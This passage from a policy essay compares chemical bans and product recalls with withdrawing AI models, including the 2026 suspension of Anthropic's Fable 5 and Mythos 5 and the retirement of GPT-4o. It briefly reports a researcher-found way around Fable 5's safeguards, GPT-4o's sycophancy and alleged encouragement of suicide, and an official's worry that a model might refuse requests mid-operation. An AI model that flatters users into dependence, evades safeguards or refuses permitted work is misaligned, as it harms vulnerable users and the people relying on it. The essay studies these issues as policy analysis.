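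Unused foam is much easier to deal with because it sits in labelled containers and fire engines whose owners are known. Several American states, including Massachusetts and New Hampshire, have run programmes to collect it from fire departments. The collected foam must then be disposed of. In its 2024 guidance, the EPA favoured hazardous-waste landfills, deep underground injection and high-temperature destruction as less likely to release PFAS, but only high-temperature destruction gets rid of the chemicals. The remaining remedies for foam already in the ground are expensive. Stone, writing in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review* in March 2026, reports that the EPA expected its drinking-water limits to cost $1.5 billion a year and that some industry analysts put the figure at $3.8 billion. Stone also counts nearly 20,000 lawsuits over firefighting foam.

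New supply has also continued in some places. Dosunmu and colleagues write that when 3M left the market, other producers took over because customers still wanted PFOS and no law prevented them from making it. The agreement on PFOA bound only the eight companies that signed it. *Extending the Monitoring of Perfluoroalkyl Substances in Arctic Air* reports that by 2023, PFOA in the air at Alert, in the Canadian Arctic, had climbed almost back to its 2013 peak, possibly because production had moved from the United States and Europe to China. PFOS was still at one-twentieth of its level a decade earlier, though it too had begun to rise again in 2019.

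### The chemicals that replaced them

Most companies that gave up PFOS and PFOA still needed something that repels both water and grease, and they usually chose another PFAS. Dosunmu and colleagues treat this as a textbook case of regrettable substitution. The replacements included GenX, ADONA, F-53B and various compounds with shorter carbon chains, and many closely resemble the originals in structure. Regulators let them onto the market with little or no data on their hazards, and many later turned out to persist in the environment and travel long distances. Companies also tend to need more of the replacements, because the eight-carbon chain in PFOS and PFOA works best.

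Companies used PFHxS as a substitute for PFOS, which the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty on persistent pollutants, restricted in 2009. The treaty's members added PFHxS 13 years later, in 2022. PFHxS leaves the body more slowly than PFOS, with a half-life of 7.3 years in retired workers. F-53B, another PFOS substitute, may stay in the body even longer, with half-life estimates of up to 15.3 years.

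Dosunmu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the substitutes for PFOS and PFOA build up less in the body and are less toxic. They also write that hazard data exist for only a few of the thousands of known PFAS. They analyze policy history and don't measure what share of substitutions did more harm than good, but they make a good case that the phase-outs themselves encouraged harmful substitutions. Regulators wanted quick results and set short deadlines, while proper toxicity testing takes years, and a company whose substitute fails has to start over. A close relative of the banned chemical is therefore the easiest choice.

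Their remedy is to regulate chemicals in groups. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006 and then worked through other PFAS one at a time. In July 2021 five national authorities announced that they would propose restricting the whole family of about 10,000 chemicals. The EU chemicals agency's economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years later, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee backed restrictions, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) expects legislation early in 2027. The proposal has moved away from a plain ban. Since August 2025 it has included options for temporary exemptions and continued use under controlled conditions, because some products, such as certain medical devices, have no good alternative to PFAS.

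In the meantime, the EU has added a smaller group, the long-chain PFCAs with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to its list of persistent pollutants, as Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports. Enforcement is uneven, and the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that a third of member states do not check whether companies obey the PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

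American federal policy on PFAS has become narrower. As of March 2026, McGuireWoods reports, the EPA planned to keep its drinking-water limits for PFOS and PFOA but extend the deadline for water suppliers to meet them from 2029 to 2031. It planned to drop the limits for PFHxS, PFNA, GenX and certain mixtures. Federal limits would then cover the two chemicals that American industry has already given up, but not some of their replacements. Several states are broadening their restrictions. From 2032, Minnesota will ban all products containing PFAS, except where the use is "currently unavoidable".

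Chemical regulators made the mistake of banning substances one at a time, and AI regulators could make it more easily. A new PFAS takes a company years to develop and bring to market, while a fine-tuned version of a banned model can appear within days. An order covering a whole family of models would avoid this problem, but it would also cover versions whose makers had already fixed the fault. If an evaluation lasted five and a half years, like the EU's, most AI models would be out of date before it ended.

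### PCBs in sealed equipment

PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are oily liquids that resist burning and conduct electricity poorly, so manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with them for decades. In 1976, Congress voted to ban the manufacture of PCBs. Monsanto, the main American producer, stopped making them in 1977, after activists, regulators and the press had damaged its reputation and profits.

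The American ban let owners go on using PCBs in completely sealed equipment. This was sensible in that PCBs inside an intact transformer expose almost nobody, and replacing every transformer at once would have been very expensive. But owners had no deadline for removing the last of these transformers. They can run for forty years or more, and some leak, catch fire or end up in a scrapyard where nobody knows what is in them.

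The Stockholm Convention gave its members until 2025 to take PCB equipment out of use and until 2028 to deal safely with the resulting waste. (The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.) In 2016, four decades after Monsanto stopped making PCBs, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that countries had eliminated about 3 million of some 17 million tonnes of PCB oil and contaminated equipment, or less than a fifth. The 17 million tonnes includes the weight of entire machines and of oil with only traces of PCBs in it. The world's factories made little more than a million tonnes of the pure substance.

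Electrical transformers containing PCBs should be among the easier products to recall, because they are large, stay in place, and belong mostly to electricity companies that keep records. Recalling them was difficult largely because many countries lacked the money and the incinerators to destroy PCBs safely. AI regulators would not have that problem, since deleting a model file costs nothing. They would instead have to establish that whoever deleted the file had not secretly kept a copy, which is not a concern when a utility hands over a transformer.

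### CFCs and the treaty that worked

Chemists developed CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) in the 1920s to replace the ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide used in early refrigerators, which were flammable, corrosive or poisonous. CFCs were stable, did not burn and had low acute toxicity. Their stability also let them drift up intact to the ozone layer, where they destroy ozone, as Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Under its later amendments, rich countries largely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

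The Montreal Protocol controls the production and trade of CFCs but doesn't require anyone to hand in an old refrigerator or strip the insulation out of a wall, so much of the existing stock stayed in place. Around 2020, foams and old equipment still held on the order of a million tonnes of CFC-11, the CFC that manufacturers used most for blowing foam. The gas leaks out slowly, or all at once when someone crushes a refrigerator or demolishes a building. It has a half-life of about 36 years in the air.

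The ozone layer is recovering anyway. A United Nations scientific panel concluded in 2022 that it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty could succeed without collecting the old stock because the damage depends on the total chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere. Most uses of CFCs, such as spray cans, released them quickly, so ending production cut emissions steeply. The slow leak from foams delays the recovery but doesn't prevent it.

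Ending production was also unusually feasible. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they had substitutes to sell. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and a common fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase those down too.

Scientists could check from a distance whether governments were keeping their word. In 2018, atmospheric researchers reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently using newly produced CFC-11 to make foam. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The air measurements had shown that A(t) in the formula was above zero when it was supposed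 to be zero.

### How far the comparison holds for weights

A weights file does not break down. Disks fail and people delete files to save space, but a copy is as good as the original, so there is no natural half-life to put into the formula. The more serious difference is in A(t), because the remaining copies of a model can be used to make more, unlike the PFOS left in a person's blood. After a withdrawal removes 99% of a model's copies, someone who still has one may be able to restore the rest in an afternoon, whereas the 1% of a chemical left after a ban shrinks or stays the same.

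A stored model does nothing until someone runs it, so the equivalent of a chemical's stock is the number of copies in use. The comparison with chemicals would be too optimistic if only the number of files mattered.

The number of copies in use can fall while the number of files rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with 1,000 copies, all in use. People copy the file often enough to double the total every year, but they also switch to better models, so the share of copies still in use halves every six months. After three years there are 8,000 copies, of which one in 64, or 125, is still in use. If the share halved only every two years, about 2,800 would be in use, nearly three times as many as at the start. Use declines only if people abandon the model faster than they copy it, and the real rates surely differ from one model to another.

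AI models also fall out of use less evenly than chemicals decay. PFOS declined at a steady rate in the retired workers because the body treats one molecule much like the next. The users of an AI model are less alike. People who misuse an old model have little reason to switch, and a company that has tested its product with one particular model may keep it for years, much as utilities kept their transformers. Use would probably drop quickly at first and then level off, with the remaining users less and less typical of the original ones. A half-life calculated from the first few months would be far too short.

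Cheaper hardware also slows obsolescence. A model that only a specialist firm can run today may run on an ordinary computer some years later, especially if compressed. Newer models will outperform it by then, but it will still be able to do whatever made it dangerous, unless defences have improved.

The harm may also persist after people stop using the old model. They leave it for something more capable, and if the fault was a dangerous ability, the successor may well have more of it. GLM-5.3, for example, is better at finding security holes than the model it replaced. This is regrettable substitution, even though no ban caused it. A fall in the use of a withdrawn model could therefore look like success while the risk was growing.

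Regulators would also find it hard to tell how much a withdrawn model was still being used. They knew that PFOS was declining because the national survey had drawn blood from thousands of people, and they detected the illegal CFC-11 because it showed up in the air. A model running on somebody's own machine leaves nothing comparable to sample. Companies that host models can count their customers' requests, but this would give regulators only a partial measure of use, covering the users who are easiest to reach.

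## How many recalled products are actually fixed or returned

Product recalls leave better records than chemical bans do. Scientists have to sample blood or air to find out how much of a banned chemical is left, whereas a carmaker knows how many cars it built and American law requires it to report how many it has repaired. Completion rates vary widely. Tesla repaired more than 99.9% of the cars in one 2026 recall within a month, while household-product recalls that rely on a press release reach only about 6% of the units in people's homes. Much of the difference comes from whether the company can reach the owners and how much the owners then have to do.

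### How the road-safety agency counts repairs

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and, within 60 days, write to the owners by first-class mail. If it has no remedy yet, it sends an interim letter and a second one when the remedy is ready. It reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

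NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the agency's standard formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

The vehicles counted as remedied include those that a mechanic inspected and found to need no repair. The completion rate also excludes vehicles that owners have scrapped or exported, since these are no longer available to repair, and this exclusion matters more. If a carmaker recalls 1,000 cars, owners have already scrapped or exported 100 of them, and dealers repair 550, the completion rate is 550 out of 900, or 61%, instead of 55%.

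NHTSA applied the formula to 3,297 recalls of cars, vans and light trucks from 2010 to 2022, covering 336 million vehicles, with each vehicle counted once per recall. The major manufacturers had remedied 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter of reporting. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022.

These rates give large recalls more weight. In one of NHTSA's examples, Fiat Chrysler repaired all of roughly 700 vehicles in one recall and 86% of roughly 3,000 in another. The weighted rate is 89%, whereas a plain average would be 93%. The weighting can matter a good deal, since a quarter of the recalls involved fewer than 600 vehicles and the largest involved more than 5 million.

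More recent figures are slightly better, though they also cover heavy vehicles and school buses. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) puts the average completion rate at 67.0% for recalls issued in 2023 and 73.4% for those issued in 2024. The 2024 figure may be too high, because it includes recalls that quickly reached 100% but leaves out slower ones that have yet to file a fifth report. The average was 66.7% for recalls issued in 2014 and has moved between about 61% and 73% since, with no clear upward trend.

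Completion rates also vary widely around the averages. The rates in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, which covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025, range from 0% to 100%. Manufacturers supply all of these figures, and NHTSA has little means of checking them.

### Age, delay and the manufacturer

NHTSA tested thirteen characteristics of recalls and kept the three that best predicted completion rates: the age of the oldest vehicle, the delay before a remedy was available, and the manufacturer. A statistical model using only those three came within ten percentage points of the true rate for about 60% of recalls. NHTSA has since listed the faulty component as another significant influence.

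Age matters most. Among recalls issued in 2022, the completion rate was around 40% when the oldest vehicle was a 2015 model and around 85% when it was a 2023 model. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealer has the first buyer's address. Older cars have often changed hands, and their owners visit dealers less. (One table in the 2025 report gives 34% for vehicles aged four to nine years and 63% for those aged ten or more. This contradicts the report's own text and its figures by model year, so the two rows have probably been swapped.)

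Recalled vehicles are also less likely to be repaired when the remedy is delayed. A manufacturer that had a remedy within 60 days could expect to repair roughly 80% of the vehicles, compared with roughly 50% when the remedy took a year. NHTSA used recalls with at least five quarters of reports after the remedy became available, so owners having less time does not by itself explain the difference. The agency suspects that some owners give up or lose interest after finding that they can't yet get the repair.

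Delay may not explain the whole gap, though, because slow recalls also tend to be large, presumably because a manufacturer needs much longer to find parts for 2 million cars than for 600. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

Subaru's 2018–2022 recalls had an average completion rate above 80%, while BMW's averaged 49%. NHTSA warns against concluding that one company performed better than another, because they recalled different cars for different faults and the agency has no data on the owners' incomes or how worried they were.

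The thirteen characteristics included whether the description of the risk contained words such as "crash", "fire" or "death", but the final model included none of these words. This is weak evidence that people respond no faster to more dangerous defects, because the wording is a poor guide to the danger. NHTSA points out that even a recall over a misprinted tyre-pressure label may mention a crash.

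### The Takata airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold carmakers airbags whose inflators could burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car, especially after years of heat and humidity. The recall was very hard to carry out because some of the cars were 20 years old and there were far too few replacement parts.

The fault in Takata airbags could kill car owners, and the repair was free, but by the fifth quarter of repairs Mercedes-Benz had completed only 12.2% of them, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. Every major manufacturer with Takata airbags except Land Rover had a lower completion rate for them than for its other recalls.

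NHTSA responded with a programme it had never tried before. It coordinated repairs across manufacturers and decided which cars should get scarce parts first, based on their age and exposure to heat and humidity. Manufacturers also stepped up their outreach and offered incentives. NHTSA reports that completion rates have improved significantly since 2018, and that the cars still unrepaired are mostly old ones. The low early rates could therefore be raised, but doing so took years of effort from the regulator and the companies.

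Takata's faulty part was in cars from many manufacturers, much as a single AI model can be inside many companies' products. The supplier may not know who the final users are, so each company that built the part or model into its products has to find its own customers. A regulator can help by deciding which products to deal with first.

### When the seller doesn't know the buyer

Even Takata's recall had the advantage that American states register cars and keep the owners' addresses. They don't register child seats, tyres or spare parts, and a much smaller share of these is fixed or returned after a recall. In 2021, 2022 and 2023, none of those categories had an average completion rate above 40%, compared with 61% to 73% for vehicles. NHTSA considers the lack of reliable owner information the main reason.

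Most household products have the same problem. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees them, calls the completion rate the correction rate. At CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), compliance official Carol Cave presented an analysis of 865 closed cases. (Her slides dated the cases to fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but a later staff report, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), starts the period in 2014.) Companies had corrected 65% of the products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers had already bought.

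The 65% is high because it includes products that were never sold to consumers. Suppose a company has made 1,000 heaters, and 630 are still in warehouses and shops when it announces a recall. It recovers all 630, plus 6% of the 370 in people's homes, or about 22. That makes 652 heaters out of 1,000, or 65%, although 348 of the 370 buyers still have theirs.

Now suppose the company waits until it has sold 900 of the heaters. The remaining 100 come back, and so do 54 of those it has sold, again 6%. The overall rate drops to 15%, even though the buyers responded exactly as before. An overall rate like this is largely a measure of how early the company acted. (These numbers are invented, and real companies don't recover everything. In fiscal year 2016, manufacturers corrected around 90% of the units they still held.)

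The completion rate for an AI model recall could mislead in the same way, with hosting sites and cloud companies in place of warehouses and shops. If a regulator counted their copies together with those on private machines, it could report a respectable rate even though almost every private copy remained.

Cave compared recalls by how companies notified buyers. When companies could contact all or nearly all buyers by email, letter or telephone, consumers had about 50% of the products corrected. When recalls depended on a press release, the figure was 6%. The consumer correction rate for all the cases together was also about 6%, so direct notice can only have covered a small share of the products.

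The comparison probably overstates the effect of direct notice, because CPSC did not assign products to the two methods at random. Companies tend to know who bought their expensive products, and people make more effort to get expensive things corrected. Consumers had 4% of products priced under $20 corrected, compared with 32% of those priced at $10,000 or more. Two recalls of emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help, are better evidence for direct notice. Each involved about 200,000 transmitters, all already with consumers, and Cave described the correction rates as extremely high. The companies had everyone's contact details, and the customers knew they might die if a transmitter failed.

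Another speaker, Walt Sanders, described advising a company that had sold 425 bicycles with cracked $8,000 frames. The company had every buyer's name, so it wrote to them all and repaired the frames without issuing a press release. Sanders called the recall very effective but gave no completion rate. Few sellers of mass-market goods have such a list, so Williams made improving direct notice to buyers a priority for the agency. Suggestions from the workshop included letting customers register a product at checkout or by scanning a code.

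Even with direct notice, about half of the products were not corrected, or at least not recorded as corrected. A company that reaches everyone still has to persuade them to act.

### Products that people throw away

Several people at the workshop objected to the figures. Charles Samuels, a lawyer with Mintz Levin, told CPSC that it was measuring the wrong thing by comparing the number of products a company had distributed with the number the company could prove it had corrected. He thought CPSC should look at how many were still in use, since some people throw a product away when they hear about the recall, repair it themselves, or use it more carefully.

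The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later made much the same criticism. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) found that the commission relied on the correction rate alone, which may be a poor measure of recalls of cheap products that people throw away instead of claiming a refund.

The error could be large. Suppose a company has sold 1,000 toasters, and 400 are already in the rubbish when it announces a recall. Another 200 owners hear the news and throw theirs out, and 40 ask for a refund. The correction rate is only 4%, but the recall has cut the number of toasters in use from 600 to 360, removing 40% of the danger. NHTSA's formula avoids part of this problem by leaving out scrapped cars. That difference is also a reason not to compare the 61% for cars directly with the 6% for household products.

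Other gaps in the data may make recalls look more effective than they are. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a child-safety charity, pointed out at the workshop that CPSC had analyzed only closed cases, and that a recall with a poor response is likely to stay open longer. Cave replied that those cases would eventually close and enter later figures. GAO also found that, for recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of the companies had submitted more than three quarters of the monthly progress reports they owed.

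Kids In Danger requested progress reports for 96 recalls of children's products from 2022 and received 34 that were complete enough to use, according to its report *Recall Reality* (2024). On average, companies had successfully recalled 22% of the products that were with consumers. (The report gives the average for all products as 46% in one place and 43% in another.) Companies had used a secrecy provision in the consumer safety law to black out 23 of the other reports, which tended to be for the largest recalls. For example, the public can see 17 months of reports on a recall of 84 baby mirrors but nothing about the progress of a recall of 2.2 million baby rockers.

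The 22% is an average across recalls, so the recall of 84 mirrors counts as much as a recall of many thousands of products. The figure is plausible for small recalls by cooperative companies but doubtful for the rest. The charity concludes that 78% of the products remain in people's homes, but it doesn't account for the ones people threw away. The share still in use is presumably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

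Deleted AI models would be even harder to count than discarded toasters. Many people will have deleted a model to make room for a newer one before any recall, and they have no reason to tell anybody. If a regulator divided confirmed deletions by total downloads, it would get a very low rate whether or not the withdrawal had worked. The regulator could use NHTSA's formula only by subtracting the copies that no longer exist, which nobody records.

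### Repairs sent over the air

A growing number of recalls require nothing of the owner. If a car's software is faulty, the manufacturer can often fix it with an over-the-air update, a corrected version sent over the internet. According to NHTSA figures, recalls repaired at least partly this way covered about 21 million vehicles between 2021 and 2025, roughly one in seven of all vehicles recalled.

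Tesla's camera recall of spring 2026 shows how quickly a manufacturer can correct a software fault. On 10 April, Tesla's engineers learned that a new software version could leave the rear-view camera's screen blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. They stopped distributing that version the same day and sent out a corrected one on 11 April. Tesla then spent two weeks working out which customers' cars had the fault, and on 27 April it decided that a recall was required.

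Tesla filed the recall on 4 May for 218,868 cars. By then more than 99.92% of them had the correction installed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), leaving fewer than 180 without it. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. It planned to post the legally required letters on 3 July, nearly three months after sending out the correction.

That rate comes from Tesla, and the recall was unusually easy. It covered only cars that had run the faulty version, which Tesla had been sending to customers. A car that never connects to the internet would probably not have received the fault. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how many owners of all Teslas, or of connected products in general, could be reached this way. Updates also can't replace an airbag, but they remove the main obstacles in ordinary recalls, since nobody has to read a letter, book a repair or wait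 for parts.

Past research on why owners respond to recalls may be a poor guide to future ones. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) recommended that NHTSA repeat such research regularly, partly because over-the-air repairs could change the findings. NHTSA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026.

### A complete recall that may not have worked

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has even more control than Tesla because it owns every car. It told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it knows which software each car is running. When its cars were driving past stopped school buses, Waymo updated all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It had no owners to notify, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and the completion rate was 100%.

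A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. Most of the reported school-bus incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record, a website that tracks such cases. The agency has not yet reached a conclusion, and better reporting could account for some of the later incidents. A completion rate counts the cars that received the remedy, whether or not it worked.

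Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could drive them into closed construction zones at speed. It kept the cars off freeways while it worked on an update, and let them return on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, the cars had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, with no collisions or injuries. California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country.

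Waymo filed two more recalls days after California's ban, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing. The other concerned the closed lanes, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it had no final remedy as of 30 November.

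The closed-lane recall had dealt with the danger by then because the cars were no longer taking freeway trips, even though none had received a final repair. Earlier in the year, Waymo had also restricted where its cars could go in bad weather because they were liable to drive into standing water on faster roads. Every affected vehicle had that restriction by 20 April, while engineers were still working on a permanent repair (NHTSA published the details in its reply to the company).

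This is encouraging for regulators who want to withdraw an AI model. Nobody yet knows how to reliably repair some faults in AI models, but a company that hosts its model controls it much as Waymo controls its fleet, and can restrict it or switch it off without knowing what is wrong with it.

### What the owner stands to gain

Owners have a reason to cooperate with most recalls, because hardly anybody prefers the defective version. A car owner gets a working airbag for free, and the buyer of a faulty heater gets a refund or another heater. Cave noticed that consumers responded well when a company let them choose between remedies, and that many were willing to have a product repaired, perhaps because they wanted to keep it.

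People who have downloaded an AI model may well prefer to keep it, especially if they want it for the ability that led a regulator to withdraw it. Others use the model for harmless work and would lose something they rely on. The developer could offer them a repaired version, as a carmaker would, and many companies would probably take it because they have customers and legal risks to consider. But the repaired version would have to be ready when the notice went out, because the car recalls suggest that people who can't get the remedy straight away are less likely to return for it.

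The completion rate is the share of owners the company reaches multiplied by the share of those who act. CPSC's figures suggest that when a company reaches nearly everyone, about half act. As a rough calculation, if the developer of an open-weight model could reach a fifth of the people who have it, and half of those deleted it, the completion rate would be 10%. More than half might act, because deleting a file is much less trouble than posting a heater back to the factory. But they would get no refund, and nobody could check whether they had deleted it.

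Recall statistics also depend on repairs being permanent, as they are when a dealer replaces an airbag. Someone who deletes an AI model can download it again within hours if another copy is online, so even an accurate completion rate for a model could soon be out of date.

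## Withdrawing models that run on the developer's servers

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it without users having to do anything, much as Tesla can correct its cars' software over the air. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models on the day the US government ordered it to restrict them. The shutdown went much further than the order required because Anthropic had no way to carry out the narrower restriction.

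### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

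At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use them without a licence, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

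Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other hostile countries might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the technology locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On this account, the withdrawal was meant to be temporary.

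The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

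They also disagree about how dangerous the model was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

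Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the shutdown did very little to restrict the ability that had alarmed officials, because people could use other models.

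Anthropic has an interest in this result, which conflicts with what Fox Business reported, that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the comparison covers only the flaws in one report. Lutnick was also worried about what foreign intelligence services might later get out of the model, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats its safeguards much more broadly.

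The government relaxed its position in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Anthropic described the recipients as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. At this stage, officials apparently trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted filters.

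On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. It isn't clear how much the new classifier mattered to the decision compared with Anthropic's promises.

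### Users who want a model back

An Italian regulator's order had already led to the withdrawal of a hosted model in one country only. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

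A block by country is much easier to apply than a block by nationality, because an internet address gives a rough location. Users can easily evade it, though, with software that makes them appear to be somewhere else. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks significantly more. The timing suggests that many programmers got back to ChatGPT or found a substitute within days, though the study doesn't show how many did each.

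Italians could use VPNs to evade the ban because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide, a VPN could not restore access because the model was not running in any country. A regulator who limits a withdrawal to one country therefore has to accept some evasion, because preventing it would mean cutting off people elsewhere who have nothing to do with the problem.

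Users who can't evade a withdrawal can still complain to the company. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users were attached to the older model's warm manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested and petitioned again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure somewhat understates the attachment, because people on the free plan could not select GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people.

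OpenAI was free to change its mind about retiring GPT-4o because no regulator had ordered it to. A government order would have removed that freedom, but users would have been just as unhappy. If a model's fault is that it flatters people and makes them dependent on it, the users who fight hardest to keep it may include those it harms most. OpenAI had to reverse a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and several families have sued the company, alleging that the model encouraged their relatives to kill themselves.

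Most users had switched to a newer model by the second attempt, as they tend to when one is available. This suggests that a company can reduce resistance by waiting, giving notice and offering a good replacement, but a regulator dealing with an urgent danger can't wait six months.

### The Pentagon's seven months

Institutions find it harder than individuals to change models, even when they want to. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

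By then Maven, a Palantir system that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in military operations in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported. Scientific American explained that technicians have to remove each connection separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Operators who have learned how one model tends to fail also have to learn how its replacement tends to fail.

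On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had been transferred. The Maven work had moved months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but finished only around the start of October because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report citing the BBC. The process took a little over seven months.

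The Pentagon was a willing customer with money, technical staff and the authority to give orders, and Anthropic left the models running while the Pentagon looked for replacements. If Anthropic or a regulator had shut Claude off in one evening, as happened with Fable 5, the military would have had to do without it during a war. Few hospitals or electricity companies could replace a deeply embedded model faster, although most have less strict security rules.

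Michael says the change has gone well and that Maven's users like the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Anthropic's, though he has an incentive to say so. He also told Vincent that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. He had seen the danger in January, after Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in its raid on Venezuela. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he recalled that he began to imagine the software going down or refusing a request during the next operation.

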